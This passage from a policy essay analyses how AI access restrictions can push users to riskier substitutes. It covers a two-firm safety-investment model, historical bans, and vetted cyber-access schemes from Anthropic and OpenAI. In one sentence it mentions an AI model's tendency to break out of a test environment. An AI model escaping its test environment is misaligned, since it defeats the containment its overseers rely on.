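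In the simplest version, safety is a single number. The maker brings the model to safety level *a*, at a cost of *a*². The application company then raises it to a final level *b*, at a cost of (*b* − *a*)². Safer products sell better, so the finished product earns revenue equal to *b*. In the paper, the two companies learn the rules and then bargain over how to divide this revenue. This example assumes an equal split to keep the arithmetic simple.

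Without a rule, the application company adds safety until the next bit would cost more than its half of the extra revenue. It stops after adding 0.25, whatever level it starts from. The maker therefore knows that any safety it builds in will carry through to the finished product, so it also adds 0.25. The finished product has a safety level of 0.50, and each company makes a profit of about 0.19.

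Suppose a regulator requires the application company to reach a safety level of at least 0.49 and requires nothing of the maker. If the maker invests nothing, the application company has to do all the work, at a cost of 0.240. Its half of the revenue is 0.245, so it still makes a small profit and stays in business. The maker also gets 0.245, at no cost, which is more than it earned before. It therefore stops investing, and safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49. The maker could not have done this without the rule, because the application company would have stopped at 0.25 and their revenue would have halved.

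The fall is small in this example, but other floors cause a larger one:

| Minimum safety level | Maker reaches | Final safety | Maker's profit | Application company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.30 for the application company | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.40 for the application company | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| 0.49 for the application company | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
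| 1.00 for the application company | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the maker, 1.00 for the application company | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

If the companies split revenue equally, the rule reduces safety when the floor is between 0.375 and 0.50. A lower floor changes nothing, because the maker earns more by continuing to invest. A floor at or above 0.50 can't reduce safety, since the product has to be at least as safe as it was without the rule. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor reduces safety under any revenue split that gives each company a share. The range of harmful floors is wider when the maker's share is larger.

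In the last row, duties on both companies double safety and raise both profits by a third. The companies could not reach this result by agreement alone, because once the maker had invested 0.50, the application company would earn more by adding 0.25 than the 0.50 it had promised. The rule prevents this by making the promise binding. A strong floor for the application company alone also doubles safety in this example, but the maker takes all the profit.

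The result depends on customers paying more for safer products. If they didn't, the maker would have no reason to invest in safety without a rule, and so would have no safety investment to cut. The economic model also assumes that the application company can make up for any safety work the maker leaves out. That is plausible for some protections, such as checking clinical notes for errors, but much less so for correcting an AI model's tendency to break out of a test environment, which the application company may have no way to do. The basic version also has only one maker. In a competitive market, an application company left with all the safety work could look for a safer AI model to build on.

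Laufer and colleagues also simulated three application companies whose products differ in performance as well as safety. A safety floor on the application companies alone made two of the three products less safe than they were with no rule. Adding a floor for the maker avoided this. These companies were simulated, and nobody has yet shown that a real AI developer reduced its safety work because a law covered its customers.

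This effect differs from switching because the doctor keeps using the same application, built on the same company's model. Records of who uses which model, like OpenRouter's, therefore could not reveal it. Researchers would have to look at the maker's spending on safety, or test its models before and after a rule took effect. They would also need to study a rule that places duties on someone other than the model's maker. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act don't fit, because they place duties on the makers of the most powerful models. New York City's law on automated hiring tools comes closer, because it makes employers responsible for having the tools checked for bias, even when another company built them.

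## What makes harmful substitution smaller?

A restriction is less likely to backfire if people who lose the product have something safer to move to, which lowers the share of lost use that goes to a riskier substitute (d₁ in the earlier formula). It is also less likely to backfire if the product was the most dangerous one available and did a lot of harm per use (h). Regulators can also reduce how much use people lose (Q) by restricting only the dangerous uses. AI companies are trying to do this by vetting customers who want a model's full hacking abilities. They have published figures on what approved users achieve, but none on what rejected applicants use instead.

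### Covering the riskier substitutes

When a law bans one product by name and leaves a similar one on sale, d₁ tends to be high. Britain banned the stimulant mephedrone in 2010, and sellers moved to similar drugs that the law did not yet list. In 2016 Parliament banned the supply of almost every mind-altering substance, with exceptions such as alcohol and caffeine. A 2018 Home Office review found that shops had largely stopped selling these drugs and that fewer adults took them. But street dealers had taken over much of the trade, and many homeless people still used synthetic cannabis. The broad ban seems to have deterred casual buyers more than dependent ones.

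Widening a rule to cover more products reduces harmful switching only if those products are riskier than the one first restricted. The American order of June 2026 covered two Anthropic models, so customers could still use Anthropic's older models or OpenAI's. Gordon pointed out that similar controls on OpenAI and Google might follow, which could shut foreign organisations out of the best American models completely. That would remove many of the safer alternatives while anyone could still download GLM-5.2, so the share of users moving to open-weight models would probably rise.

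### Safer alternatives and later deadlines

Offering a safer alternative lowers d₁ because fewer people need the dangerous one. From 1995, French family doctors could prescribe buprenorphine, an opioid much less likely than heroin to stop a person's breathing, and overdose deaths fell by about four fifths in four years. Other measures probably helped, and some patients injected or sold the drug. When OxyContin was redesigned, Americans who could no longer crush the pills were not offered a comparable alternative.

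An AI company can build an alternative into its service. When Fable 5's filters blocked a request, the older Opus 4.8 answered it, so the customer stayed with a supervised model. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 refusing to write an attack on a known software flaw but offering to write a tool to check for it. In another version of the refusal, the model tells the user how to apply for wider access. These offers work only if the alternative can do the job. Hugging Face's security team needed to analyse real attack commands, so it switched to GLM-5.2.

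Phasing in a restriction gives people time to build or find a replacement. In 2016 the owner of California's last nuclear station, Diablo Canyon, agreed to close it by 2025, so that the state could add cleaner power first. In 2022 legislators, fearing shortages, voted to keep it open until 2030. In the earlier example, where coal replaced a fifth of a closed reactor's output and gas 30 per cent, closing the reactor a year later would avoid about 58 deaths from the replacement power and cause about 0.3 from the extra year of nuclear power.

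Waiting does far more harm if the restricted product is the main danger. Sri Lanka had about 2,000 fewer suicides a year in the decade after its first pesticide bans. If the bans caused most of that fall, a slow phase-in would have led to many more deaths. Deadlines can also slip, as California's did, and companies may use the extra time to adopt whatever substitute is easiest, as European makers of receipt paper did with BPS.

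### Banning the worst product first

Switching cannot make a ban do more harm than good if the restricted product is at least as harmful as every substitute, because the break-even diversion is then 100 per cent or more. Sri Lanka's choice to ban the most toxic pesticides first fits this rule. So does the European Union's ban on "nudification" apps, which use AI to turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, usually without their consent.

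The EU's ban on nudification apps began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), and it also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Nudification apps exist to produce the harmful image, so their users have few safeguards to lose by switching. Some may turn to a foreign website or run an open-weight image model at home. If 70 per cent of the lost use moves to equally harmful tools, the ban still prevents 30 per cent of the harm. If those tools are one and a half times as harmful, perhaps because victims find it harder to get the images removed, the ban reduces harm only when less than about 67 per cent of the use moves, so at 70 per cent it slightly increases harm.

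The ban is too new for anyone to have measured where users went. A rule aimed at the worst product can also miss much of the harm if ordinary products can do the same. Around the start of 2026, many people on the social network X used Grok, a general-purpose chatbot, to digitally undress women in photographs.

### Vetted access to powerful AI models

A rule that blocks only a dangerous use gives harmless users no reason to switch to a substitute. But someone has to recognise that use, which is difficult with hacking because a defender checking that a repair works may need the same attack program as a criminal. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore decide what to allow partly based on who is asking.

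In April 2026, Anthropic gave a first group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. The group included 11 large organisations, such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 others that maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) promised them up to $100 million of free use. In June, the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

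In October Anthropic opened three levels of access to applicants and moved Glasswing's members to the highest. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the requirements. OpenAI runs a similar scheme called Daybreak, with two levels:

| Level of access | Who can apply | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense | Organisations and individuals with a paid account | Investigating attacks, studying malicious software, confirming flaws |
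| Anthropic: Red Team | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised attacks that test a system's defences |
| Anthropic: Specialized | Organisations, for up to 25 users, after a review with the US government | Testing critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Defensive work, with fewer refusals on some models but not on GPT-6.2 Astra |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced testing, with fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra and access to some specialised hacking models |

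OpenAI had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces by September, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). It also promised $1 billion of subsidised access, training and support for water companies, local governments, small banks and other defenders with little money. OpenAI took the same approach with the Astra model, releasing it broadly but limiting its full hacking power to a small group of testers, according to Fried's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (2026).

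Developers can also sell a model's work without giving customers direct access to the model. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Mythos 5 has been available since August inside Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code for flaws.

There is good evidence that vetted defenders find software flaws. The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic also used its model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model rated serious and confirmed 91 per cent as real and 62 per cent as serious.

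It is less clear what the partners would have found with another model. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. That suggests the older model was a poor substitute, but Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

Vetting helps mainly because defenders keep a tool they would otherwise lose. In the earlier example with a hundred dangerous users, letting vetted defenders keep the newest model lowers the total from 3.7 attacks a year to 1.7. Vetting does little to stop criminals from moving to open-weight models.

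That benefit disappears if criminals get hold of a vetted account, and stolen keys are already a common way to gain access to Claude. Anthropic requires members to replace their keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will stop accepting long-lived keys at any level.

### Who is left out

Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. It had about 200 partners then, at most 0.1 per cent of that number. The October scheme is much more open, with a two-day target for Defense Access decisions, but independent researchers still can't apply for the higher levels at either company. A small testing firm without a recognised credential needs at least two certified testers and a year-old business registration to get Red Team Access.

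Anthropic also keeps records of most members' requests to look for misuse. This could deter organisations like Hugging Face, which did not want stolen login details to leave its own machines.

Even large public bodies can lose access. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly joined Glasswing in early June (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026). It lost access after the US order later that month, while the companies Dragos and Cisco kept theirs (Constantin, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, 2026). In September, Anthropic reportedly left the UK's AI Security Institute out of pre-release testing for the first time (Kelly, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, 2026).

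These decisions give AI companies a lot of power over the security industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security firm that is refused access may have to compete with rivals that have much better tools.

Those left out might choose another supervised service. After the June order, Japan suggested that it might turn to OpenAI for help with its cyber defences, Gordon reported. One country's suggestion is weak evidence of what a freelance researcher would do, but Anthropic could easily find out by asking people in the queue for Red Team Access which models they are using while they wait.

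### Gomes's open-weight paradox

One policy idea is to pair a restriction with a supervised alternative. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that a restriction without one moves risky activity to places auditors can't see. He expects people to turn to unofficial tools, foreign providers and smuggled chips. He thinks more activity would stay visible to auditors if governments also offered subsidised computing on monitored cloud servers, although people determined to avoid oversight would still leave.

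Gomes prefers a system in which anyone can download model weights, but the chips that run the models check and record how people use them. He proposes pilot projects for these chips, an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspectors, and several layers of safeguards. He would also hold companies liable for foreseeable harm if they distribute open-weight models commercially, protect against governments abusing the chip controls, and ease export rules for chips with certified safety features. Replacing the chips already in use would take years, and Gomes acknowledges that small models can run on ordinary computers.

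His evidence does not measure diversion. He cites an American prosecution over at least $160 million of smuggled Nvidia chips, but this shows circumvention, because the buyers got the restricted product itself. He also cites the more than two million public models on Hugging Face by 2025, but developers would have uploaded many of these without the restriction, and the number of models doesn't show how many people use them. The Gartner workplace survey, discussed earlier, doesn't measure diversion either.

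Most of Gomes's argument is about limits on open-weight models and chips, which can push people in the opposite direction from limits on safeguarded services. A company that can't download a model may rent a monitored one instead. Gomes counts greater dependence on foreign cloud providers as a drawback of restriction, and it may well be one for a country that wants control over its own AI, but that dependence also makes AI use easier to supervise.

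He accepts that access limits can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, and claims only that switching may offset the gain. Even without his evidence, the case for offering a supervised alternative is plausible, because the alternative gives ordinary users less reason to leave. How much it would reduce switching is unknown.

### Restrictions that leak or only buy time

Gomes defends chip controls by noting that door locks are useful even though they don't stop every burglary. The same reasoning supports access limits that many people get around. In the earlier example of an online service, a ban prevented 4 injuries overall when a fifth of the lost use moved to the riskier substitute. If 60 per cent of users evade the ban, its benefit and the harm from switching both shrink by 60 per cent, so it still prevents 1.6 injuries overall. Evasion could make the ban harmful overall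 if the people who evade it also take more risks, or if the most dangerous users are the ones who get through.

A weaker or later substitute can also leave time to repair the damage it might do. According to Gordon, DeepSeek estimated in 2026 that it was three to six months behind the best models. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months.

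The value of a delay depends on how quickly defenders work. Suppose critical software has 1,000 serious flaws, and in six months attackers will get a model that can exploit them. If defenders repair 50 a month, 700 will be left when the model arrives, but if they repair 150 a month, only 100 will be left. Actual repairs started slowly, and by late May developers had patched 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported. Many of the reports were recent, but some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow its reports. A government that restricts a model to give defenders time should therefore also pay for people to make and install repairs.

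### What to measure before and after

A regulator can test whether a restriction is working only if it starts collecting data before the rule takes effect:

| What to estimate | Before the restriction | After the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Lost use (Q) | Several months of use, to show the existing trend | Use among people the rule covers and similar people it doesn't, with circumvention counted separately |
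| Diversion (d₁) | Users' second choices, and which substitutes are easy to get | What the same people or devices use instead |
| Harm per use (h and h₁) | Tests of the product and its substitutes, with the safeguards that users actually face | The same tests on newer substitutes, plus counts of attacks, injuries or deaths |
| Loss to legitimate users | Which useful work depends on the product | Whether that work stopped, became slower or moved elsewhere |

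Figures for dangerous users need to be separate from the totals, since their choices could be very different from other users' choices. Usage data will not be enough for rare harms, such as a major cyberattack, so investigators would have to record which models attackers used.

Introducing a rule in stages makes its effect easier to measure. An AI company that tightens a filter could first apply it to a randomly chosen half of its accounts, unless the danger is too urgent to wait. Comparing the two halves would show how much the filter reduced use. To learn what people used instead, the company would also need volunteers who share records from their devices, as Comscore's panel members do, or help from a marketplace such as OpenRouter.

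The measurements also have to continue long enough to capture slow switching. If users adjust as slowly as the OpenRouter developers described earlier, a two-week study will capture less than a quarter of the switching, while an eleven-week study will capture about three quarters. Before the rule starts, the regulator should publish its estimate of the break-even diversion and a date for comparing it with the results, so that neither supporters nor critics can change the threshold afterwards.
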